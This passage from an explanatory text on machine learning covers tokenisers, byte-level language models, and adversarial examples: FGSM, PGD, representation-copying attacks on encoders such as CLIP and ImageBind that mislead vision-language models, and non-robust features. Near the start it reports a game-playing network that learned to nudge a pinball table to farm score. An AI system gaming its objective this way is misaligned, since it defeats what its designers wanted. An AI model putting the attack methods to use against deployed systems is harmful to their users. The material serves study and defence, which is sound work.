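Architecture had a smaller effect. With random crops, shape bias ranged from 11.2% to 28.2% across the four architectures. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also replaced the usual loss with objectives that need no labels, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated. Some raised shape bias and others lowered it, but every network still followed texture most of the time.

The objective matters more when it measures the wrong thing. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network trained to score highly in a pinball video game. It learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely, without using the flippers. A real machine would have detected the nudging and ended the turn. The network had learned from raw screen pixels, but people had chosen the score as its objective and written the simulator that allowed the trick.

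### How raw is the input?

A photograph reaches a network as pixels, but text usually passes first through a tokeniser, a program that splits it into words and fragments of words, called tokens. The language model receives an identifying number for each token. People build the tokeniser separately, before the model's training starts. In byte-pair encoding, a common method, a program starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a size that people have chosen, usually between 30,000 and 300,000 tokens. According to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the model behind ChatGPT receives "LMU München" as "LM", "U" and "München", with no direct access to the letters in the city's name.

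For this reason, *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes current language models as "not fully end-to-end". A tokeniser can also lose information, as a hand-designed feature can. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of T5, a language model whose tokeniser cannot represent curly braces. Many programming languages depend on braces, but T5 cannot learn to tell where they were, however much code it is trained on. Other tokenisers contain rules about numbers. One splits 1337 into 133 and 7, so the value of a digit depends on where the number is cut.

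Sometimes a tokeniser discards information by design. The tokeniser of a model called XGLM converts decorative characters, such as letters in circles, into plain ones. This conversion is in effect a designed feature, and it helped when Altıntaş and colleagues restyled their test questions with such characters. A model with this tokeniser lost 11% of its accuracy, against an average of 53% across 14 tokenisers. However, the model cannot write the decorative characters or tell them from plain ones.

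### Models that read bytes

Computers store text as bytes, each of which takes one of 256 values. A model that reads bytes needs no learned vocabulary, but its input is at least four times as long, so it takes a lot of computation to run. Most recent designs therefore group the bytes inside the network, do most of the computation on the groups, and convert the result back into bytes.

*Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) forms the groups by predictability. A small language model, trained separately, gives a probability p(b) to each possible next byte b, and from these a program computes the entropy:

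H = −Σ p(b) log p(b)

Entropy is low in the middle of a familiar word, where the next letter is easy to guess, and high where many continuations are possible. A new group starts wherever entropy exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold to give the average group size they wanted, then lowered it from 0.6 to 0.1 when using their main model because this improved its results.

An 8-billion-parameter version of the byte model was tested on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the right ending for a passage. On passages with dropped letters, repeated letters, odd capitals and similar changes, it scored 64.3%, while a token model trained on the same data scored 56.9%. On clean text the two were close, at 80.6% and 79.1%. Llama 3.1, a token model trained on about 16 times as much data, also scored 64.3% on the altered text, so more data can make up for the tokeniser on this test. It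 did not do so on tasks about individual letters. When asked whether a word contained a given letter, the byte model scored 55.9% and both token models scored zero.

H-Net, the system in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), goes further and learns the boundaries together with everything else. In one version it groups the bytes once, and in another it groups the groups again. The researchers also built a version that follows a fixed rule and cuts at spaces and similar characters. They trained all the models on the same clean text with matched computation, at the scale of a token model with 1.3 billion parameters. These are the HellaSwag scores, where guessing gives 25%:

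| Model | What sets the boundaries | Clean text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | tokeniser built beforehand | 58.0% | 32.3% |
| H-Net, fixed rule | spaces and similar characters | 61.5% | 39.8% |
| H-Net, one stage | learned | 59.5% | 38.6% |
| H-Net, two stages | learned | 62.2% | 40.9% |

Most of the gain on altered text came with the fixed rule, before the network learned any boundaries. The one-stage network mostly learned to cut at spaces anyway. Learned boundaries were more useful in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. The gain also depended on the kind of alteration. The two-stage model beat the token model by 61.7% to 43.0% on text in capitals, but did slightly worse on another of the five kinds. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), which adjusts how the network places boundaries, also found a large advantage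 on capitals, 39.7% against 29.6% for a token model.

The results look more modest when the tokeniser is the only thing that varies. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, the same starting weights and the same mix of data. They measured robustness on about 5,000 questions, many of them variants that native speakers of five languages had written with typing errors, missing accents and other realistic changes:

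relative drop = (accuracy on original − accuracy on altered) / accuracy on original

The byte model's average drop was 0.22, and the model with Llama 3.2's tokeniser dropped by 0.26. From a starting accuracy of 75%, the two would fall to about 58% and 56%. The smallest drop, 0.17, came from a model whose tokeniser had 32,000 tokens and was built only from English text, so careful design of the tokeniser did more for robustness in this test than removing it. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this tokeniser did well because it cuts the same word in fewer different ways. Its model was less accurate on the original questions, however.

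Even bits per byte, the usual measure for comparing byte and token models, depends on the tokeniser. It is the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text, and researchers commonly regard it as neutral. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) demonstrates the dependence with models that have learned nothing. If such a model spreads its probability evenly over 256 possible bytes, it needs 8 bits per byte. If it spreads its probability evenly over 65,536 tokens that average four bytes each, it needs 16 bits per token, or 4 per byte. Lower is better, so the tokeniser alone makes the second score twice as good. Comparing accuracy on the same questions, as in the results above, avoids this problem.

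People must also choose the architecture of a model that reads bytes. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained 24-layer models on 4 billion words and tested them on tasks such as inserting and swapping letters. A model that kept bytes separate in every layer scored 76.6%. A model that grouped bytes in most layers, with a layout much like the Byte Latent Transformer's, scored 54.9%, and a token model scored 39.7%. But the grouped model trained twice as fast as the pure byte model, and the token model more than three times as fast. Grouping bytes saves money but loses some of the detail that was the reason for reading them. *Byte Language Models* (2026) instead keeps individual bytes throughout the network.

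Minixhofer and colleagues made a byte model by converting a finished token model, using less than 1% of the usual training. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.1% on tests of character knowledge, against 56.0% for the original. Some of the gain came from extra training examples about spelling, and three earlier byte models trained without such examples scored below the original. The conversion preserves human choices, because it trains the new model to put its boundaries where the old tokeniser put them and keeps the old table of tokens as an additional input. Minixhofer and colleagues add that UTF-8, the standard that assigns bytes to characters, is itself a tokeniser. Its designers had mainly the Latin alphabet in mind, and a Chinese character takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter.

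Byte models are improving quickly. In October 2026 the voice-AI company Cartesia reported in *From Tokens to Bytes I* that a newer H-Net matched an open token model of 3 billion parameters while using a tenth of the data and computation. This is the company's own comparison. In the same month, researchers at LMU Munich wrote that byte models were not yet a viable alternative in practice.

### Which errors go away

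Learning from raw data removes one important kind of error, in which a designer discards information that would have been useful. HOG discards most of the colour in a picture, but a network that receives the pixels can use colour if it helps. Byte models avoid the same mistake in text, where a tokenizer's vocabulary may lack a character such as the curly brace. However, a network can learn only from the data that reaches it. Krizhevsky and colleagues shrank AlexNet's pictures to 256 by 256 pixels before training, and no training could restore the lost detail.

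An end-to-end system is also simpler to repair. Someone has to invent any feature missing from the older pipeline, whereas developers can correct a network that learned from wrong labels or smooth blue borders by fixing the data and running the same training again. Northcutt and colleagues published corrected versions of their test sets, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith more than tripled ResNet-50's shape bias without changing its architecture.

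But somebody has to notice the error first, and the person who could have noticed it is now often a labeller or whoever wrote a download script, rather than an engineer thinking about features. Anyone who reads HOG's description can see what it omits, but nobody wrote down the aeroplane rule. The difference is one of degree, because the older system also learned its weights from data, and nobody noticed its reliance on the copyright mark for almost a decade.

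Labeling errors are hardest to find when they are consistent. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a benchmark of scanned documents whose labels came from tags that non-specialists had added to material indexed for lawsuits. Reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning, the algorithm that Northcutt and colleagues had used, estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0% and found at most 22.8% of the wrong labels. It flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability, but a model trained on a consistent mistake learns to predict that mistake confidently. The human review took seven people about two years.

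## How a small change to the input moves a representation

An attacker can deliberately cause a network to make mistakes, in addition to those it makes because it learned from wrong labels or smooth blue borders. The attacker works out which change to the input moves the network's representation, and therefore its prediction, the furthest. That change can be too small for a person to notice.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

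An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and measure it with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

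A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If black is 0 and full brightness is 1, an ordinary image file stores each number in steps of 1/255. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to eight steps. Changing all of them by eight steps gives an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a smaller L2 length, 1, but is about 32 times the L∞ budget. An L∞ budget therefore allows faint changes everywhere, while an L2 budget also allows a strong change in a few places.

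Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the worst change found within the budget. Nobody can try every possible change, so a stronger attack may lower the figure. The budget also can't be too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could classify correctly.

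### The first attacks

According to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), this line of work goes back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended such attacks to nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files that used about 100 hand-designed features, each the number of times a certain keyword occurred in the file. Removing a keyword could corrupt the file but adding one was easy, so they defined the attack's budget as the number of keywords it could add.

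The attack by Biggio and colleagues computes how the detector's score changes with each feature, takes a small step that lowers the score, and repeats. If a step exceeds the limit on changes, the attack moves back to the nearest point within it. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector. The neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because their scores were flat around most malicious files and the attack had no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, and the attack worked far better, which showed that the networks were still vulnerable despite their flat scores.

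Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label for a picture and searched for the smallest change, measured by L2 length, that made the network give that label. They found a hardly visible change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. On AlexNet, changes with an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps, made the network label a range of unrelated pictures as ostriches.

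Random noise reduced accuracy much less than adversarial changes did. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits. This made the digits hard for a person to read, yet 51% were classified correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a linear model has adversarial examples if it has enough input dimensions. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier described these examples as lying in pockets that random sampling rarely hits, and others had suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear, which is nearly the opposite explanation.

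Suppose a linear readout works directly on the pixels x, with weights w and a constant b. Adding a change δ shifts its score by

w · (x + δ) + b − (w · x + b) = w · δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can set each δᵢ separately. The largest shift comes from moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that all the terms add up:

largest shift = ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

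If each input can change by up to ε, a weighted sum of n inputs can shift by up to εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For example, a small colour picture has 3,072 inputs. If the weights are plus or minus 0.01 and each input can change by up to 8/255, one input can shift the score by only 0.0003, but all of them together can shift it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 = 0.96. If the score is the log-odds of the right class, this can lower the probability of that class from 70% to 47%.

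With random signs, about half the terms are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift is then √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The chosen change alters every pixel by the same amount as the random one but has √3,072 times the effect, or about 55 times. This explains why noise was harmless in Szegedy and colleagues' tests.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this attack on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. That budget is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them. The attack uses the trained weights unchanged and doesn't depend on a bug in the program.

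### From one step to many

A deep network has no single list of weights from pixels to score. Near a given input, however, its loss L behaves roughly like a linear function, with the gradient in place of w. Backpropagation computes this gradient as it does in training, except that the attacker holds the weights fixed and takes derivatives with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

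x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The correct label is y, and sign(…) replaces each derivative with +1 or −1. Computing the change takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. With a perturbation budget of 0.25, the method raised a deep network's error rate on handwritten digits to 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On small colour photographs, a budget of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

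FGSM relies on the gradient at the starting point, but the gradient of a nonlinear network changes along the way, and a pixel that should have gone up at first may later need to go down. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))]

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on a 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. Four steps up bring it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. A later step can bring it back down. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and may run the attack several times.

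The difference between FGSM and PGD shows most clearly on networks trained to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues trained one that classified 87.3% of unaltered small photographs correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. When the budget is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that the two methods find similar changes.

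PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step helps, even though a more harmful change exists elsewhere. To test for this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended far apart but at very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they noted that their runs can't rule out a rare, much more harmful change.

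*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested how linear real networks are. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the output is an exactly linear function of the input within each region. The paper reports that a picture and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the line between them crosses significantly more regions than a line in a random direction. It concludes that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. The result does rule out the network being one linear function over the whole range of allowed changes. But a function made of many short linear pieces can still rise fairly steadily, and FGSM's success suggests that the loss often does.

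### Copying the representation of another picture

Both FGSM and PGD usually aim at the label. But a label covers a large region of possible representations, so a wrong label alone doesn't show how far the representation has moved. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, attacked the representation itself. They took a source picture x and an unrelated guide picture g, and searched for a small change that makes the network's representation of the source match that of the guide:

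minimise ‖h(x + δ) − h(g)‖² while no pixel value changes by more than 10/255

Here h(x) is the representation at a chosen layer. The objective contains no label. The main test used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and the 4,096 numbers in its last layer before the output. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, each with a source and a guide, the network gave the altered picture the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's. Five other networks gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases. The changes were barely visible and showed no trace of the guide.

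Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the altered representations looked unusual. In 71% of the CaffeNet pairs, the altered picture had the same three nearest neighbours among real pictures as the guide had. The older method of Szegedy and colleagues, which aims at a label, produced representations that fitted in less well among those of real pictures. Krizhevsky and colleagues had looked up closest matches in the training set to show that AlexNet groups dogs with dogs. Someone who did the same for an altered picture could therefore conclude that it shows whatever the guide shows.

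The linear explanation works less well for attacks that move a picture's representation toward that of a chosen guide picture. When Sabour and colleagues ran the attack on a linear approximation of the network around the source picture, the altered representation kept at least 80% of its original distance from the guide's. The attack on the full network cut that distance to half or less in most layers, if the allowed change to the picture was large enough. The attack evidently depends on the network's nonlinearity as well as its slope at the source picture.

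They then attacked copies of CaffeNet with random weights to test whether training creates the weakness. The table gives the remaining distance between the altered picture and the guide in the layer of 4,096 numbers, as a share of the distance between the source and the guide. The middle column is for random weights made perpendicular to one another.

| Budget | Trained network | Random, perpendicular weights | Ordinary random weights |
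|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 10/255 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 15/255 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25/255 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

An attacker could move the representations in an untrained network almost as easily as those in a trained one, so the network's structure may be part of the cause. But an untrained network's representations have no useful meaning, so moving them does no harm. The comparison suggests that ordinary training makes the readout depend on the representation without making the representation harder to move.

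The attack did not always work on handwritten characters and low-resolution pictures, where Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to allow a change large enough to make the guide image visible. It also often failed on the same layer of a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles.

### One encoder, many systems

In 2015 a representation usually served one classifier. Developers now often build many systems on the representation from one large pretrained network, called an encoder. CLIP, for example, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar representations. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) lists image search, language models that accept pictures, and text-to-image generators among the systems that use CLIP. An attacker who can move the encoder's representation doesn't need to know which of these systems will receive it.

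Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, tested this by pushing the representation as far as possible from where it started. Their attack minimises the cosine similarity between the old and new representations, after subtracting the average representation of many pictures:

minimise cos(h(x + δ) − μ, h(x) − μ)

The study covered 18 pretrained models and used 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with a budget of 8/255. One test kept a DINOv2 encoder fixed and trained separate readouts to name the objects in a picture and to mark their outlines. An attack aimed at one readout did the most damage to that task but had limited effect on others. The attack on the representation disrupted both tasks.

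Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, instead moved the representation to a place of the attacker's choosing. Encoders such as ImageBind give pictures, sounds and text representations in one shared space, so the target can be a sentence:

minimise 1 − cos(h_image(x + δ), h_text(target))

With standard limits on the size of the change, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, meaning that a classifier built on the encoder chose the attacker's target. The same altered inputs also misled systems that generate pictures and text. Real pictures lie only moderately close to their captions in the shared space, and the attack could bring a picture closer than that to a false caption. Amazon's Titan has secret weights, so Zhang and colleagues started from changes built on open encoders and refined them by querying Titan.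 They succeeded on 42% of examples.

To succeed, an attack that moves a representation must also change the model's final answer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes how a typical model answers questions about pictures: the encoder's output passes through a projector, which converts it into a form the language model accepts, and then through the language model. A change could lose its effect at either stage, but attacks on the encoder often do change the answer. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports strong results against several such models using gradients from the image encoder alone. Leaving out the language model also made the attack faster and reduced the memory it needed.

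*Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) found that gradients for coarse tasks, such as labelling a whole picture, conflict with those for fine-grained tasks, such as labelling each pixel, and that it is hard for existing attacks to affect both kinds at once. So one altered picture can affect every system built on the same encoder, but it won't necessarily harm them all equally.

### More pixels, smaller changes

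In the linear formula, the largest shift grows with the number of inputs n if the average weight size m stays the same. But m may shrink in a higher-resolution picture, because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical and a readout can spread the same evidence over more, smaller weights. If m shrinks as fast as n grows, the extra pixels don't increase the largest shift. An experiment is needed to find out whether they do in practice.

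In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The pictures showed vegetable seeds, food, and scenes made by ten AI image generators, which the networks had to tell apart. At each size they trained four architectures in four ways, three of which included a defence, making 192 networks in all. They measured the smallest change that fooled each network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The table gives their results for the most robust network at each size, converted to a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value, in steps of 1/255.

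| Pictures | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Fall in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | about 15 times |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | about 6 times |
| AI-generated scenes | 2.2 | under 0.5 | over 20 times |

On all three sets, the necessary change per pixel value was much smaller for the larger pictures, but the total L2 length of the change grew by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.6. The length grew because the larger pictures contain 39 times as many numbers, while the mean squared error fell by less than a factor of 39. Whether high resolution makes a network easier to fool therefore depends on the measure. The change per pixel is probably more relevant for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

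Forcing a particular wrong label took surprisingly little extra distortion. The mean squared error was on average two to four times that of an attack that accepted any wrong label, and the gap was usually smaller for larger images.

Several mathematicians had argued that adversarial examples should be expected in high dimensions. If the pictures in each class are spread smoothly through the space of all possible pictures, then almost every picture lies close to the edge of its class, and some small change moves it across. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the share of this space filled by real classes shrinks at least exponentially as pixels are added. Real classes are therefore far too concentrated for the theorem behind the argument to apply, and with the measured values, its lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero. They leave open whether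 the trend comes from geometry, the data or the way people build networks.

### Changes that a small budget leaves out

Researchers limit changes to a small norm because norms are easy to compute and small changes keep the true label fixed. Real attackers may have other constraints. Someone who writes a malicious PDF needs the file to still run, but not to look the same, and can add dozens of keywords. Someone who attacks a camera can't edit its pixels but can alter the scene. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes printed patches and stickers as among the most widely used physical attacks. A sticker visibly changes a few pixels by much more than a budget of 8/255 allows, but people can still recognize the object underneath.

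Other harmless changes have very large norms. Moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels, or rotating it slightly, can change most of its pixel values. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that researchers fooled networks with photographic negatives, in which people still recognise the objects although nearly every pixel value has changed. Mądry and colleagues, who worked mainly with L∞ budgets, called for better measures of visual similarity. High robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 does not show that a network will withstand a sticker or a rotation.

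## Features that predict well but break under small changes

Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large shift in a network's output, but this alone doesn't explain why training produces weights that allow it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that pictures contain patterns that predict the label on normal data, even though people don't notice them and a small change can reverse them. A network trained only for accuracy uses these patterns because they improve its accuracy.

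### One coarse measurement and a thousand faint ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already shown how this can happen in a simple classification task. In a version with round numbers, the label y is +1 or −1, equally often. Each example has one coarse measurement, which equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has 1,000 faint measurements, each equal to 0.1 · y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single faint measurement is nearly useless for prediction, since its sign matches the label only 54% of the time.

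The average of all 1,000 is far better. Its mean is still 0.1 · y, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. With Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, its sign is correct with probability

Φ(0.1 / 0.0316) = Φ(3.16) ≈ 99.9%

Now an attacker shifts every measurement by 0.2 against the label. The mean of the average becomes −0.1 · y, and the probability of a correct answer falls to

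Φ(−0.1 / 0.0316) = Φ(−3.16) ≈ 0.1%

The same shift does not flip the sign of the coarse measurement, because a value of 1 becomes 0.8. A system that uses only the coarse measurement would therefore be 90% accurate with or without an attacker.

A system trained on all the measurements would behave very differently. If c is the coarse measurement, the lowest possible loss comes from these log-odds:

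ln [p(+1) / p(−1)] = 2.20 · c + 0.2 · (sum of the faint measurements)

On a typical positive example the sum is about 100, so the faint measurements contribute 20 and the coarse one at most 2.2. This classifier is right on 99.96% of normal examples and 0.2% of attacked ones. The attacker's shift is a fifth of the noise in each faint measurement, and it could be smaller if there were more faint measurements. With 100,000 of them, a mean of 0.01 each would give the same accuracy, and a shift of 0.02 would make the classifier fail.

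Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off in their task. If the coarse measurement is right with probability p, and a classifier makes errors on a share e of normal examples, then

robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.9, a classifier that is 99% accurate on normal examples can have a robust accuracy of at most 9%, because the attack makes examples of one class look just like normal examples of the other. After the shift, a positive example with a correct coarse measurement matches a normal negative example with a wrong one, and an accurate classifier has to call such examples negative. These examples make up 10% of normal negatives but 90% of attacked positives, so avoiding one mistake on normal data can cause up to nine under attack. More training data would not help, because the bound follows from the data distribution.

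Real data behave somewhat like this. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on handwritten digits and found that ordinary training gave weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label. When they kept only the features with fairly strong correlations, ordinary training produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker features raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness.

### The definitions

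Ilyas and colleagues generalised this example. They take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature f so that its mean over the data is zero and its variance is one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here x is an input and E is the average over the inputs and labels in the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature's sign agrees with the label, so ρ is a lower bound on how strongly the two are correlated. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

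E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Δ(x) is the set of changes that the perturbation budget allows, and the minimum is the value at the change δ that hurts the feature most on that input. A useful, non-robust feature has a positive ρ but doesn't meet the robustness condition for any γ ≥ 0, because its average correlation with the label becomes negative under attack.

In the example above, the coarse measurement has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a budget of 0.2 lowers it to 0.6, so it is robust. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives a formula for the robust usefulness of any linear feature with weights a₁, …, aₙ. For an L∞ budget of ε it is

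robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · (|a₁| + … + |aₙ|) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum. For the average of the faint measurements, the weights add up to 1 and s is 0.105. Its usefulness is 0.1/0.105, or about 0.95, and the budget subtracts twice that amount, leaving −0.95. The average is therefore more useful than the coarse measurement but non-robust. With a budget of only 0.05, its robust usefulness would be 0.48 and it would count as robust.

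Ordinary training favors features that predict well, whether or not they still do so after small changes to the input. People choose how large a change counts as small. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, caused by a mismatch between the changes people consider small and the changes that matter for telling the classes apart.

Ilyas and colleagues analyzed this mismatch for two normally distributed classes. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, measurement A has a mean of y and a standard deviation of 1, and measurement B has a mean of 0.1 · y and a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of each measurement predicts the label correctly 84% of the time, and each typically contributes 2 to the log-odds of the correct class. A shift of 0.2 against the label lowers A's contribution from 2 to 1.6 but B's from 2 to −2, because the shift is ten times larger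 relative to B's spread. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker who is penalized for making larger changes does the least harm when the data are equally spread in every direction.

### A training set rebuilt from a robust network

The theory predicts that removing non-robust features from the training pictures should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They first made a robust network by adversarial training, meaning training on pictures perturbed to be as harmful as possible within a budget. Then they rebuilt each training picture x in three steps:

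1. Pick another training picture at random as the starting point.
2. Change it by gradient descent until the robust network's representation of it is close to its representation of x.
3. Give the result the label of x.

In the new picture, the features that the robust network uses have nearly the same values as in x. Any other features should keep their values from the starting picture, which is unrelated to the label. Sabour and colleagues had attacked ordinary networks by copying representations in a similar way, but their changes were too small to reveal the guide picture. With a robust network and no limit on the change, the new picture visibly resembles the class of x.

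Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the normal test set. As a control, they built a second training set the same way, but used an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The budgets in the table are L2 lengths. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a picture, shifts each number by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps.

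| Training | Normal accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the pictures raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget. So the architecture and the training method cannot be the whole cause of adversarial examples. But the network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

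*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with AutoAttack, a more reliable attack than PGD. Robust accuracy was 18.9% at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, but only 12.4% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Without random flips and crops of the training pictures, robust accuracy at the L2 budget fell to 8.2%.

A replication in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. A network trained on robustified pictures had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at an L∞ budget of 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, while an adversarially trained network scored 83.2% and 61.6%. To find out why, Crawford and colleagues used the first network to rebuild the training set a second time. The new pictures looked mostly like their random starting points, as they do when an ordinary network guides the procedure.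 Crawford and colleagues concluded that non-robust features had survived in the robustified pictures and that ordinary training had picked them up again. The experiment still shows that the training data affect robustness, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two kinds of feature.

### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

The other main experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to teach a network to classify normal pictures. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and then made a new training set:

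1. Choose a target class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list, so that cats become deer.
2. Change the picture within an L2 budget of 0.5 to make the network assign it to the target class.
3. Label the changed picture with the target class.

To a person, the resulting images look like normal photographs with wrong labels. Labels chosen at random are occasionally correct, but those chosen by the fixed rule are always wrong. They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects.

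| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet, and the results are far above that. A person would learn nothing useful from the first training set and would learn the wrong names from the second. The network must have learned from the perturbations. Since what it learned worked on normal test pictures, those pictures must contain similar patterns associated with their true classes.

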